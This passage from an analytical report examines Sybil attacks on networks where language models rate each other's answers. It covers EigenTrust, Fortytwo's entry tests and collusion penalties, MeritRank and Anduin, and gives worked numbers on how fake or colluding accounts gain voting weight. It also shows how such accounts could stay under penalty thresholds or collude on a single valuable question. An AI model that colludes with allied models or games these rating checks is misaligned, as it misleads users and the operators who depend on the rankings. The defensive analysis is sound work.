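If the honest raters differ from each other, *p* is their average, with each rater counted in proportion to its weight, and *q* is calculated the same way for the attackers. If *p* and *q* are both zero, the formula is undefined, because the two groups exchange no trust and each keeps its starting weight. This happens with the copied pattern of ratings above.

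Suppose three honest models each have strength 1 and *k* Sybils each have strength 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would prefer an honest model's answer to a Sybil's two times out of three. Each honest rater divides its trust among all the models, including itself, in proportion to their strength, as in EigenBench. With one Sybil, the strengths total 3.5, so *p* is 0.5 / 3.5, or 14 per cent. With five, they total 5.5, so *p* is 2.5 / 5.5, or 45 per cent. The table gives the Sybils' combined weight for three ways of rating.

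| Number of Sybils | Sybils rate honestly | Sybils give honest models 10% of their trust | Sybils give honest models nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 59% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 71% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 63% | 86% | 100% |

Duplicating a model increases its owner's voting weight even when nobody gives a false score. An owner who enters a mediocre model five times instead of once raises its combined share from 14 to 45 per cent, and with enough copies the share approaches 100 per cent. This happens because each copy enters the trust matrix as a separate candidate, and the trust it receives reduces everyone else's share. If the honest models treated the five copies as one candidate of strength 0.5, the copies would together receive 14 per cent of those models' trust.

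Extra accounts also help the attacker by giving ratings. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, describe a Sybil attack as "phantom feedback from fake identities". In this example, the feedback matters more than the number of copies. One Sybil that keeps 90 per cent of its trust for itself holds 59 per cent of the weight, which is more than five copies hold if they rate honestly.

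A ban on self-ratings would stop that lone attacker but not an attacker with two accounts. Under the ban, a single Sybil must give all its trust to the honest models, and its weight falls to 17 per cent. If the attacker adds a second Sybil and each gives the other 90 per cent of its trust, the two together hold 77 per cent of the weight.

If the Sybils return no weight to the honest models, the honest models lose a fraction *p* of their current weight in every pass. With five Sybils and equal starting weights, the honest models' combined share falls from 37.5 per cent to 20 per cent after one pass and to less than 2 per cent after five.

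Equal voting would give the five Sybils five votes out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. The eigenvector method gives them less than that if they rate honestly and more if they collude. The two methods give them the same weight when the Sybils assign about 27 per cent of their trust to the honest models. The honest models lose weight in this example because they rate the Sybils' answers fairly and the Sybils do not rate theirs fairly in return.

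The formula treats *p* as fixed, so it does not account for honest raters noticing the attack and lowering their scores. It also does not describe Fortytwo, where Sybils would have to make enough of the comparisons to determine the final ranking. They would then gain reputation because their comparisons agreed with that ranking.

### Why identities cost so little

Running many accounts takes little extra equipment, because one server can run a model for all of them. Accounts can be nearly free, and faking a reputation typically cost a few US cents on the blockchain registry that Xiong and colleagues examined. A Sybil that only rates others may not need a model, since a short script can rate its allies 5 and everyone else 1. If the system requires written reasons, one model can write them for every account.

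The owner can also make the copies look different by giving each its own *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. One account might answer the tenancy question as a cautious solicitor in numbered points, and another as a friendly adviser in two paragraphs. Both would rely on the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes. Chong and colleagues openly used one model as three respondents in their trial of LLM-Net. Instructions can change ratings as well as style, as they did for EigenBench's historical figures.

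Software that recognises the underlying model would help only partly, because it cannot identify an account's owner. Fortytwo's test group included 17 copies of gpt-oss-120b. In an open network, 17 such nodes could have 17 honest owners or a single dishonest one, and their answers might look the same either way. A limit of one account per model would stop the dishonest owner, but it would also cut Fortytwo's group from 36 nodes to three.

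Douceur's requirement that participants have equal resources is especially hard to meet here, since a hobbyist with one graphics card and a company with a data centre may join the same network. Deposits and entry tests can make each account harder to obtain, but they do not remove the difference in resources.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system can have at most two of three properties: handling any kind of contribution, relying on no trusted party, and fully resisting Sybils. They do not prove this, but it fits peer rating well. A network can check proofs of storage or computation automatically, but no such proof exists for good legal advice. Designers of an open network that rates such advice without a trusted party should therefore expect some Sybils and try to limit what they gain.

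### Whether a closed panel is safe

Forged accounts are not a threat to a closed panel, where the operator chooses every model. The operator acts as the central authority that Douceur's proof assumes is absent, so outsiders can't add extra accounts.

But the operator usually certifies only that the names on the list are different, which does not guarantee independent judgement. Two companies can build products on the same openly available model, or one company can sell a model under two names. Douceur warned about relying on someone else's records in this way. CFS, a storage system of the time, identified each computer partly by its internet address, so it depended on the bodies that hand out addresses. A proposed privacy feature for a newer address standard would have weakened CFS, without any change to CFS itself, by removing much of those bodies' control. Similarly, a panel could lose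 some diversity if a supplier switched two products to the same underlying model.

The formula *p* / (*p* + *q*) also does not depend on who owns the accounts. If the five weaker models in the example were related models that the operator chose in good faith, rather than Sybils, they would still hold 45 per cent of the weight when they rated honestly, giving the other three models 55 per cent of their trust. If a slight self-preference lowered that trust to 40 per cent, the related models would hold a 53 per cent majority, although nobody had forged an account or agreed to collude.

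A developer could produce the same effect on purpose by entering several versions of its model in a benchmark that allows this. The operator of a closed panel can see how many versions each developer has entered, and can refuse some or count them as one. On an open network, the developer could enter each version under a different name.

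## Making new identities expensive: stakes, entry tests and collusion penalties

An open network cannot detect how many parties own its accounts, but it can require each account to put up money, spend computing time, prove that it belongs to a person, or start with little voting weight and gain more slowly. These requirements stop attackers who want many accounts for almost no money or effort. They do much less against an attacker with one good model and a modest budget, because honest participants must meet the same requirements, which limits how strict they can be.

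### Why newcomers must start with little trust

If new names are free, a participant with a bad record can drop its old name and return as a stranger. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem as a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

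With permanent names, players can trust strangers. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and refuses to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the last round, so cheating is not worthwhile. But if new names are free, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again, earning 2 points a round instead of 1. One remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them at first. If the dues last one round, a serial cheat loses 1 point for every 2 gained, which averages half a point a round. The player would earn more by keeping one name and cooperating.

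Friedman and Resnick prove that when a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large population achieves much more cooperation than this one. If players instead threatened to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, one typing error would end cooperation for good. Free names therefore put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats returning under new names.

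A voting system can give newcomers little weight at first and let them earn more. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* gives the example of Sporas, an early reputation system in which newcomers start at the lowest possible reputation, so nobody can improve a bad record by starting again. But this also means an excellent new model has almost no influence at first. Nor does a low starting weight stop an attacker who opens many accounts at once, since a hundred newcomers with a hundredth of a vote each have a full vote between them. Limits on each account, such as ten ratings a day, have the same weakness unless opening an account takes money or effort.

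An owner may also sacrifice a good reputation if cheating pays more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital that brings in future work. Suppose a node with a good reputation earns $5 a day, while a new account would earn nothing for its first 30 days. Abandoning the old account costs the owner $150 in lost earnings, so a $200 bribe for one false answer would be worth taking. A better reputation is worth more to keep, but it also increases what the owner can gain by cheating, because users trust the node with more valuable work.

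### Fake ratings where names are nearly free

Public registries of AI agents show how people behave when identities cost almost nothing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agents had registered on blockchains by October 2026. Many of them appear to do nothing. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum study by OB-David, covers about 34,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registry on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95 per cent had no recorded clients, owners had registered about 61 per cent in batches, and agents rarely rated each other. These figures exclude work that leaves no trace on the blockchain, so some of the agents may be more active than they seem.

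Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers on three blockchains as coordinated Sybils. Without those reviewers, 86.8 per cent of rated agents on Base would have no ratings left, compared with 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15.8 per cent on Ethereum. Among agents that also had genuine-looking ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the typical agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

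Xiong and colleagues identified Sybils by looking for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This method may flag unrelated people who used the same source, so the true share of Sybils could be lower. Some individual cases are clearer. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts never made another transaction.

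The registry does not require reviewers to show that they have used the agent they rate. On each chain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A rating on Base typically cost 0.27 US cents, and a single score of 100 could lift the median agent's average above 90. The median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a rating. The registry also issues identities as transferable tokens, so an owner can sell an identity along with its ratings.

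### How high a fee would have to be

A fee deters an extra identity only if it exceeds what that identity earns. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example in which all identities share a reward of 10 equally and each identity costs 0.1. Against three other participants, a player with one identity receives a quarter of the reward and makes 2.4 after the fee, while a player with two receives two fifths and makes 3.8.

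By the same formula, the player would do best with 14 identities, earning about 6.8 after fees. To make a second identity unprofitable, the fee would have to rise to 1.5, which is 60 per cent of an honest participant's fair share of 2.5. That fee covers a single payout, so if participants pay once and then share rewards for a thousand rounds, it must be a thousand times as high.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose shrinking the total reward as more identities join. If identities are free and all receive equal shares, each new one would have to cut everyone's share at least in half. Otherwise, a participant could earn more by adding a second identity. Ten honest participants would each receive at most 1/512 of what a lone participant would get, so few networks could attract members on those terms.

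Fees also keep out some honest people. Friedman and Resnick note that a registration fee wastes nothing, because the money goes to somebody else, but it excludes participants who expect to gain little. In a network of language models, those might include hobbyists whose models make different mistakes from everyone else's.

### Deposits, computing work and proof of personhood

A deposit is cheaper for honest participants than a fee because they get it back when they leave. It shows that the owner had money to lock up, but nothing about the model or who owns the other accounts. Its advantage is that the network can confiscate it. In the example of the $200 bribe, losing a $500 deposit would raise the cost of cheating from $150 to $650. Gatta and colleagues caution that larger deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort participants put in.

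The network can confiscate a deposit fairly only if it can prove misconduct. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard allows for validators who put up a deposit and rerun an agent's work. Rerunning a calculation can expose a wrong result. If the work is legal advice, a rerun might show that the node used the model it named, but not that the advice was right or that a low rating was dishonest. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the standard's validation component on the three chains they studied.

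Computing work, such as solving a puzzle, shows that someone used processing time. But a participant can solve a puzzle without running a language model, and one machine can solve puzzles for many accounts in turn. The work also has no value to anyone else unless the network replaces the puzzle with a useful task.

Proof of personhood comes closest to stopping Sybils, because it limits each person to one account. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee gets a single online identity. Friedman and Resnick suggested a certificate that hides the holder's real name but that each person can obtain only once per community, so anyone expelled could not come back. Someone must check that nobody receives two certificates, which brings back the central authority that open networks try to avoid.

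A certificate of this kind would identify the person behind a node, not the model running on it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about online services, where credentials certify who a provider is, not how good its service is. Certified people could still all run the same model, while one person with three different models would get only one account, even though the votes of those three models might be more useful. An attacker could also pay other people to lend their certificates.

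Ramji and colleagues avoid all three requirements by using payments that participants have already made. In their system, an account can influence the ratings a buyer sees only if it has paid a provider that buyer already uses. Attackers can move money among their own accounts for little more than transaction fees, but they cannot recover money they pay to an honest provider. In tests with simulated attackers and 813 real buyers' records, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard recommendation method.

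That is a large improvement, but the sums are small. Over the 157 days of data, 162,882 buyers spent $6.1 million, or about $37 each. A fifth of $37 is about $7. Payments also show which services people buy, and a popular model may still give bad advice.

### Fortytwo's entry test

Larin and colleagues designed Fortytwo's entry test so that applicants do useful work. A new node selects its subjects and answers test questions in each. Every correct answer earns credit in proportion to the computation required, and the node may join once its credit reaches a threshold.

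A fixed set of questions would soon leak, so the system generates new ones from templates by changing the numbers, rewording the problem or combining several problems. It also reuses users' unpaid questions that were difficult for existing nodes. Larin and colleagues do not explain how the system would determine the right answers to these user questions.

The entry test keeps out scripts and weak models, which would otherwise be the cheapest way to run Sybils. But an owner with one capable model can pass it for any number of accounts, so passing doesn't show that the accounts have separate owners. Changing the numbers in the problem prevents the owner from copying old answers, but the model can solve the problem again.

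The cost of entry rises only in proportion to the number of accounts. If the test has 500 questions and the model can answer each for 1 cent, entering one account costs $5 and entering 35 costs $175.

After entry, the owner could switch the accounts to a cheaper model. Larin and colleagues rely on reputation to prevent this. If a node's reputation falls below a minimum, the node loses all of its reputation and must retake the full test. An owner who has kept the capable model can pass again for another $5, so the main penalty is losing a good record. This fits the argument about cheap pseudonyms, as long as newcomers start with little weight.

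Larin and colleagues also argue that nobody can buy a reputation, because it belongs to one cryptographic key. But an owner could sell the key, since whoever holds it controls the account.

### The penalty for ranking each other highly

To catch colluding accounts, Fortytwo records how often each node *i* ranks another node *j* in the top half of the answers. This rate, cᵢⱼ, is the number of rounds in which that happened divided by the number in which both took part. If nodes ranked at random in a group of *N*, the expected rate would be

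*N* / (2(*N* − 1))

For 35 nodes that is about 0.51. The penalty begins at 1.2 times the random rate, or about 0.62. Above that threshold, the system multiplies node *j*'s weight, in relation to rater *i*, by

exp(−λ(cᵢⱼ − 0.62))

Larin and colleagues typically set λ, the penalty coefficient, between 10 and 20. The table applies their formula to a group of 35.

| How often *i* ranks *j* in the top half | Weight *j* keeps if λ = 10 | Weight *j* keeps if λ = 20 |
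|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 44% | 19% |
| 80% | 16% | 3% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 2% | 0.05% |

The formula uses random ranking as its baseline, but honest raters put good answers in the top half more often than bad ones. An honest node that a rater places in the top half 90 per cent of the time keeps about 6 per cent of its weight, while a node that always lands in the bottom half keeps all of it. If raters agree about quality, the best nodes lose the most weight. Larin and colleagues do not say how the weights for separate pairs combine into one vote, and their experiment that removed parts of the system one at a time did not include the penalty.

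A better rule would compare a rater's support for a node with the support that node receives from other raters. A node that all raters rate highly would then keep its weight, and only support well above what others give would count as suspicious. Even this rule could penalise honest participants, because copies of one model may rate each other's answers highly without any agreement between their owners.

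Sybils can avoid the existing penalty by staying just under the threshold. In 100 rounds, they could rank each other in the top half 61 times, compared with 51 expected by chance, and lose no weight. They can also rank honestly in 99 rounds and collude on one valuable question, which raises the recorded rate by at most one percentage point. Because the system records only whether a model is ranked in the top half, ranking an ally first counts the same as ranking it seventeenth out of 35.

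Fortytwo also defends against sudden crowds by making a round count for less in everyone's reputation when the number of participants differs from the historical average. If 35 Sybils join 35 honest nodes at once, the round counts between a quarter and a half as much as usual. An attacker who adds one account a day would largely escape this, because the average would rise too. The reduction applies only to reputations, so the Sybils could still choose the answer the user receives.

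### Whether extra identities pay

Larin and colleagues argue that these measures together make Sybil attacks unprofitable. By their reckoning, an attack pays only if

revenue > entry costs + running costs + losses from penalties

The revenue formula multiplies each Sybil's reward by exp(−λc) for every other Sybil, where c measures its support for that Sybil. It leaves out the threshold of 0.62, so it reduces the reward even when support is no higher than chance. At λ = 10 and the random rate of 0.51, two Sybils would each keep about 0.6 per cent of their reward, and together earn just over 1 per cent of what one ordinary account earns. With the threshold included, they would together earn twice as much as one account. The formula as written would also remove nearly all the earnings of two unrelated honest nodes.

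The losses on the other side of the inequality are also hard to interpret. Larin and colleagues calculate them from each account's starting reputation and add them to the cost of computing without giving a price for reputation. If newcomers start with almost no reputation, as they should, the loss term is close to zero.

Larin and colleagues say that attacks with more than one identity were never profitable in their simulations when λ was above 10 and the entry test cost far more than running a node. The paper gives no details of these simulations, so readers cannot check whether they included the threshold or Sybils that stayed below it. The network's separate test with malicious nodes measured the accuracy of its answers, not the attackers' profits.

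An entry test expensive enough to make a Sybil unprofitable also makes an honest node unprofitable if the Sybil stays under the threshold, because both earn the same income. Suppose a node earns 2 cents a round and spends 1 cent on computing. Each account then breaks even after 500 rounds with a $5 test and after 50,000 rounds with a $500 test, whether its owner has one account or forty. The Sybils' owner may even spend less per account by running the model once and rewording the answer for several accounts.

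The inequality also leaves out anything the attacker gains outside the network. Entry costs of $175 for 35 accounts, plus the cost of running them, might protect advice about a tenancy dispute but would not protect an answer that decides who receives a million dollars.

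## Trusted raters and limits on how far trust can spread

Entry costs limit how many Sybils an attacker can create. A network can also limit the weight Sybils gain after they join, by measuring trust from a starting point the attacker does not control. Such a rule is not symmetric, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. The starting point can be a few trusted raters whom the designer picks, or each participant's own experience. Either way, Sybils gain little weight as long as honest participants give them little trust, but honest raters that are language models may give them a lot.

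### A fixed share for trusted raters

In EigenTrust, Kamvar and colleagues suggest picking very few trusted raters, for example the people who designed the network. In every pass, the algorithm gives a fixed share *a* of the total weight to the trusted raters and distributes the remaining 1 − *a* according to the ratings:

new tⱼ = (1 − *a*)(t₁c₁ⱼ + … + tₙcₙⱼ) + *a*eⱼ

Here eⱼ is 1 divided by the number of trusted raters if *j* is one of them, and 0 otherwise. The effect is the same as if every participant had to give a share *a* of its trust to the trusted raters, so Sybils can no longer keep all their trust among themselves.

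In each pass, the attackers gain (1 − *a*)*p* of the honest models' weight and lose *a* + (1 − *a*)*q* of their own. The weights settle when the gain equals the loss, which leaves the attackers with a combined weight of

*S* = (1 − *a*)*p* / ((1 − *a*)*p* + *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

If *a* is 0, this is the earlier formula, *p* / (*p* + *q*).

In the earlier example, three honest models gave 45 per cent of their trust to five Sybils, which gave none back and ended up with all the weight. If the designer makes some of the honest models trusted raters, the Sybils' share of the weight falls to 72 per cent with *a* at 0.15 and to 31 per cent with *a* at 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of Sybils, again assuming that they assign no trust to the honest models.

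| Number of Sybils | No trusted raters | *a* = 0.15 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 45% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 72% | 31% |
| 10 | 100% | 78% | 38% |

Adding Sybils still helps the attacker, but their combined share of the voting weight can never exceed 1 − *a*. To keep five Sybils below half the weight, *a* must be above 0.31, which is a lot to give a few raters. The trusted raters together always hold at least a share *a*, so when *a* is 0.5 they can decide any vote on which they agree, and the other models' ratings matter much less.

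The fixed share also takes weight from honest models that are not on the list. If the five weaker models were separate, honest participants, their combined weight would drop from 45 to 39 per cent at *a* = 0.15 and to 23 per cent at *a* = 0.5.

Kamvar and colleagues warn that trusted raters must not belong to a malicious group. If one of the designer's three trusted models is also one of the five Sybils, the Sybils hold 81 per cent of the weight instead of 72 at *a* = 0.15, and 54 per cent instead of 31 at *a* = 0.5. A high *a* therefore gives better protection, but a badly chosen trusted rater then adds more to the Sybils' share. With language models, even an honest trusted rater may overrate the Sybils' answers if it runs the same model as they do. That raises *p*, as does any answer that misleads the raters.

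The designer can keep the list of trusted raters secret, which makes them harder to bribe. In the EigenTrust simulations, trusted raters had above-average weights but rarely the highest, so their weights did not reveal who they were.

### How EigenTrust performed in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network with 63 honest users, including three trusted raters, and added attackers until they made up as much as 70 per cent of the network. Honest users sent a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time. When several users offered a file, the chance of choosing each was proportional to its trust, except that 10 per cent of the time the network tried a user with no trust, so that newcomers could build a record. Each attacker connected to the ten best-connected users so that it would see the most requests.

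In one experiment, the attackers sent only bad files, and each gave all its trust to the next attacker in a ring. When attackers made up 40 per cent of the network, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad if users chose sources at random. With EigenTrust, the figure was about 10 per cent, and most of those bad files came from honest users' mistakes. Without the trusted raters, the ring would have greatly raised its members' trust scores.

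The ring failed because honest users could tell that a file was bad and gave the sender no trust, so *p* in the formula was close to zero. If *p* is zero and *a* is not, the attackers' weight is zero no matter how they rate each other.

The attackers did better when they earned some trust. In a network with 53 honest users and 20 attackers, they did the most damage by sending good files half the time, which made 28 per cent of downloads bad. They did better still by dividing up the work. Some attackers, whom Kamvar and colleagues call spies, sent only good files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who sent only bad ones. The group then needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed good files with bad.

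The simulations did not include a Sybil attack, but the paper discusses one in which each account sends one bad file and then disappears. Thousands of such accounts would crowd out honest newcomers and take the 10 per cent of downloads meant for users without trust. The paper suggests making each new user read distorted text from an image, but today's language models can do this.

The simulations also assume that nobody tampers with the calculation. In EigenTrust, users compute each other's trust, and several of them settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues say that a group with more than 40 per cent of the accounts could influence the result. A panel that computes its weights on one server avoids this problem, but that server must then be trustworthy.

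The experiments in which attackers earned trust are the better guide for models that rate each other. A Sybil that runs a decent model answers most questions decently at no extra cost to its owner, and honest raters reward it for those answers. A spy can earn trust the same way and then rate its accomplices highly.

### Human raters in EigenBench

EigenBench normally has no trusted raters, but Chang and colleagues describe a version that gives people this role. Each person compares the models' responses as the model judges do, and the program turns the verdicts into a row showing how much that person trusts each model. It then mixes these rows into every model's row in fixed proportions. If two people each get a share of 0.1, a model's own judgements decide 80 per cent of where its trust goes and the two people decide the rest.

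Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, varying each person's share. With no human share, the models' scores for kindness generally fell between the scores the two people gave. None of the models was an attacker, so the test shows that people can be included but does not measure how much protection they give.

Human ratings would give less protection than EigenTrust's trusted raters do. People judge in EigenBench but do not compete, so they cannot hold weight, and their fixed share goes to the models they rate highly. If *h* is the fraction of their trust that people give to attackers, the formula's numerator becomes (1 − *a*)*p* + *ah*. Suppose people rate the five Sybils as the honest models do, so *h* is also 45 per cent. The Sybils then hold 85 per cent of the weight at *a* = 0.15 and about 62 per cent at *a* = 0.5. Even if human ratings alone set the weights,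 the Sybils would keep 45 per cent.

If people noticed that the five answers were near-copies and gave them together only the 14 per cent that one would deserve, the Sybils' share would fall to 76 per cent at *a* = 0.15 and 41 per cent at *a* = 0.5. But people have limited attention for rating answers. For EigenBench's comparison with human judgement, seven people made about 3,000 comparisons, while the models made about 30,000 for the main kindness ranking.

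### Trust from one participant's viewpoint

Each participant can measure trust outward from itself instead of relying on a common list of trusted raters. One way is to calculate the *maximum flow*. This method treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and calculates how much could flow from the starting participant to any other. In the invented network below, Ana wants to know how far to trust Dan, who is honest, and Max, who is not.

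| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 6 |
| Ana | Cleo | 4 |
| Ben | Dan | 2 |
| Cleo | Dan | 4 |
| Ben | Max | 3 |
| Cleo | Max | 1 |
| Max | each of his Sybils | 1,000 |

Dan can receive 2 through Ben and 4 through Cleo, so Ana's trust in him is 6. Max can receive 3 through Ben and 1 through Cleo, for a total of 4. The pipes from Max to his Sybils are enormous, but any trust that reaches them must first pass through the pipes from Ben and Cleo to Max. No Sybil can therefore score more than 4 or overtake Dan, whatever ratings Max invents. To get more, Max would have to persuade Ben, Cleo or Ana to trust him or his accounts more.

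This is enough if Ana wants to pick the single most trustworthy participant, but not if she is weighting a vote, because the rule calculates each score separately. Max and three Sybils would each score 4, for a total of 16 against Dan's 6. Nasrulin and colleagues call this a parallel attack. To prevent it, a rule can send one flow to everybody at once, so that Max and all his Sybils share the 4. Advogato, an early trust system, used a flow of this kind. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, this limited how many malicious accounts the system could accept.

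Seuken and Parkes limit what Ben can gain from fake identities by making trust run out as it is used. Ana's trust in Ben falls each time she does a job for someone he recommended, and he must work for her again to restore it.

These rules give Ana and Ben different weights for the same participants, but a group of models needs one decision. An open network could start the trust calculation from the user who asked the question. Two users might then receive different answers from identical votes, and a new user would have no history to start from. The designer could instead choose one starting participant for everybody, which would make that participant a trusted rater.

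### Trust that fades with distance

MeritRank, which Nasrulin and colleagues designed, limits the combined weight of all the Sybils. It runs many random walks from the starting point. At each step, a walk moves to someone the current participant has rated, favouring higher ratings. Participants gain weight when walks reach them. Each participant divides a fixed amount of trust among those it rates, so Sybils rated by the same participant share the visits that one of them alone would have received.

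Sybils arranged in a long chain could still collect one visit each as a walk passed along it. MeritRank therefore gives every walk a fixed chance of ending at each step. If that chance is 40 per cent, a walk that has reached the attacker's main account has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the first Sybil, 36 per cent of reaching the second and 22 per cent of reaching the third. Even an endless chain would add an average of only 1.5 visits for each visit to the main account.

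A further penalty lowers a participant's score when nearly all walks reach it through the same intermediary. This often penalizes Sybils, since outside trust reaches them through a few accounts, but it also penalizes an honest newcomer with a single supporter.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on almost three years of activity by 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members govern it by voting on a blockchain. The simulated attacker was always one of the ten most reputable participants, all of whom had a direct link from the starting point, and it added Sybils every week. Both penalties limited the attacker's gain, and the penalty for a shared intermediary distorted honest scores less. Nasrulin and colleagues report that this penalty removed the gain completely when its strength was 0, but this is probably a slip, because 0 switches the penalty off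 in their formula.

Fading old ratings made the attack more profitable because it gave new ratings more influence, and the attacker could supply new Sybils every week. Designers often let reputations fade to stop people from relying on old records, so this result matters, although it comes from one forum and one kind of attack.

### Payments as pipes

Anduin, the rating system by Ramji and colleagues, applies maximum flow to payments. Suppose a buyer has paid one provider $4 and is considering a new one. Two other buyers have used both providers. One paid each provider $8, and the other paid each $1. Trust flows from the first buyer to the familiar provider, then to the other two buyers, and from them to the new provider. The first buyer's $4 limits the flow, so the new provider gets a rating of 4. Two looser versions of the rule, which give more credit when several buyers agree, produce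 ratings of 5 and 8.

Sybils can affect this rating only by paying a provider that the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that in all three versions the attacker's rating cannot exceed the total of those payments. If 1,000 Sybils pay $2 in total, the rating is at most 2.

The strict version of the rule is the safest in theory but not very useful. It gave tied ratings to several providers for 78 per cent of buyers, and it put the provider a buyer tried next at the top of the list in only about 5 per cent of cases, compared with about 23 per cent for the loosest version. Under the loosest version, capturing all 813 test buyers cost 20 per cent of what they had spent, but an attacker could reach the top of the largest buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 per cent of the $12,612 that buyer had spent.

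The proof has two conditions that matter for language models. The first is that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. If it owns one, its Sybils can pay that provider and the money returns to the attacker, less a fee that averages 1.7 cents per payment. An attacker could become one of the buyer's providers by selling it a cheap, good service. The second condition is that no honest buyer has ever paid the provider the attacker wants to promote. Ramji and colleagues argue that any such payment would reflect real service. That is fair for a rating of past service, but a participant can give good service for a while in order to cheat later.

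### Making endorsers pay

In EigenTrust's simulations, the spies kept their good reputations while they supported accounts that sent only bad files. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) proposes RepuLink, a system that would penalise such spies. Participants endorse each other and separately rate each interaction. When a participant collects bad ratings, its endorsers lose reputation, and so do their own endorsers, with the penalty shrinking at each step up the chain.

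Suppose that the penalty halves at each step and that a cheat's bad ratings amount to a penalty of 0.8. An endorser who backed nobody else loses 0.4, and that endorser's only supporter loses 0.2. If the endorser had backed ten participants equally, the endorser would lose 0.04. Endorsers of honest participants receive rewards by the same calculation.

Wu and Konstantinidis show the effect with seven simulated participants over 30 rounds. Three behaved equally well, each with a 60 per cent chance of a good rating in each interaction, but one had endorsed an honest participant, one a cheat, and one nobody. Everyone started with a score of 0.8. The score of the participant who endorsed the honest one rose to about 0.87, while the score of the participant who endorsed the cheat fell to about 0.60.

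Another test of RepuLink used records from two Bitcoin trading sites where members rate each other. The full system ranked a member with a high reputation above one with a low reputation 81 per cent of the time on one site and 85 per cent on the other, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the best rival method. But the "correct" reputations came from the same kinds of ratings and endorsements that the methods used, and the test included no colluding group. The results show that RepuLink ranks members well, but not whether its penalties deter spies.

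Attackers could also turn the penalties against honest participants. RepuLink adds up the bad ratings a participant receives without weighting them by the rater's reputation, so a crowd of Sybils could damage an honest model and everyone who endorsed it. The penalties also depend on someone noticing the cheating. If a wrong answer about a tenancy dispute convinces all the raters, nobody gives it a bad rating and no endorser is penalized.

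### Why a rating differs from a friendship

SybilGuard and SybilRank defend social networks against Sybils. SybilGuard works without a central operator, while SybilRank has an operator who starts from a few trusted users. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* explains that both assume honest users have many links to each other and attackers have only a few links to honest users. Both follow short random walks from honest users and trust the accounts that the walks reach. The number of Sybils they accept depends on how many links the attacker has to honest users, and opening more accounts does not raise it.

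Suppose that 1,000 honest users have 20 honest friends each, and that an attacker with 5,000 fake accounts has persuaded ten of these users to accept a friend request. The honest users then have about 20,000 links to friends, ten of which lead to a fake account. Each step of a walk from an honest user therefore has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a fake account, and a ten-step walk has about a 1 in 200 chance. Adding another 5,000 fake accounts would not change these odds unless more honest users befriended them.

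These defences look for a narrow connection between honest and fake users, and attacks at the edges of a network can defeat them. Still, the assumption that this connection is narrow is reasonable for friendships, because people choose their friends and can ignore strangers.

A model in a rating round has no such choice, because it must score or compare whatever anonymous answers the system gives it. A good answer from an attacker earns a link, and a mediocre one earns a weaker link. In the example with five Sybils, each honest model gives them 45 per cent of its trust, so a walk from an honest model reaches a Sybil at the first step 45 per cent of the time, and within two steps 70 per cent of the time. Each new Sybil gets its own link from every honest rater, which a fake account on a social network cannot do.

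Having everyone rate everyone also weakens the other limits on how far trust can spread. Maximum flow protected Ana because all the trust in Max had to pass through Ben and Cleo. If Ana's own model had to score every answer, trust could flow from her directly to each Sybil. MeritRank's penalties need Sybils to be far from the starting point or behind a common intermediary, and neither is true when everyone rates everyone.

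Hiding the names makes it harder for allies to favour each other, but it also prevents honest raters from being cautious with strangers, such as new accounts. If the names were visible, colluding models would no longer need a secret signal to recognise each other.

A network could instead use links between the owners. Seuken and Parkes point to credit networks, where vouching for someone means promising to cover that person's debts, so anyone who vouches for their own Sybil is liable for its debts. Such links would again depend on people's choices, but they require owners who already know each other. Seuken and Parkes consider that unrealistic in many settings, and an open network for language models is meant to accept strangers.

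### Counting only ratings with costly evidence

The system records who wrote each answer, even when raters cannot see it. It can therefore collect anonymous scores but let trust pass only between participants who also have a connection that takes money or effort to create, such as a payment or work that the network has checked. A good answer alone would then not be enough to earn a link. Anduin shows that this can work with real data, because buyers choose whom to pay, much as people choose their friends.

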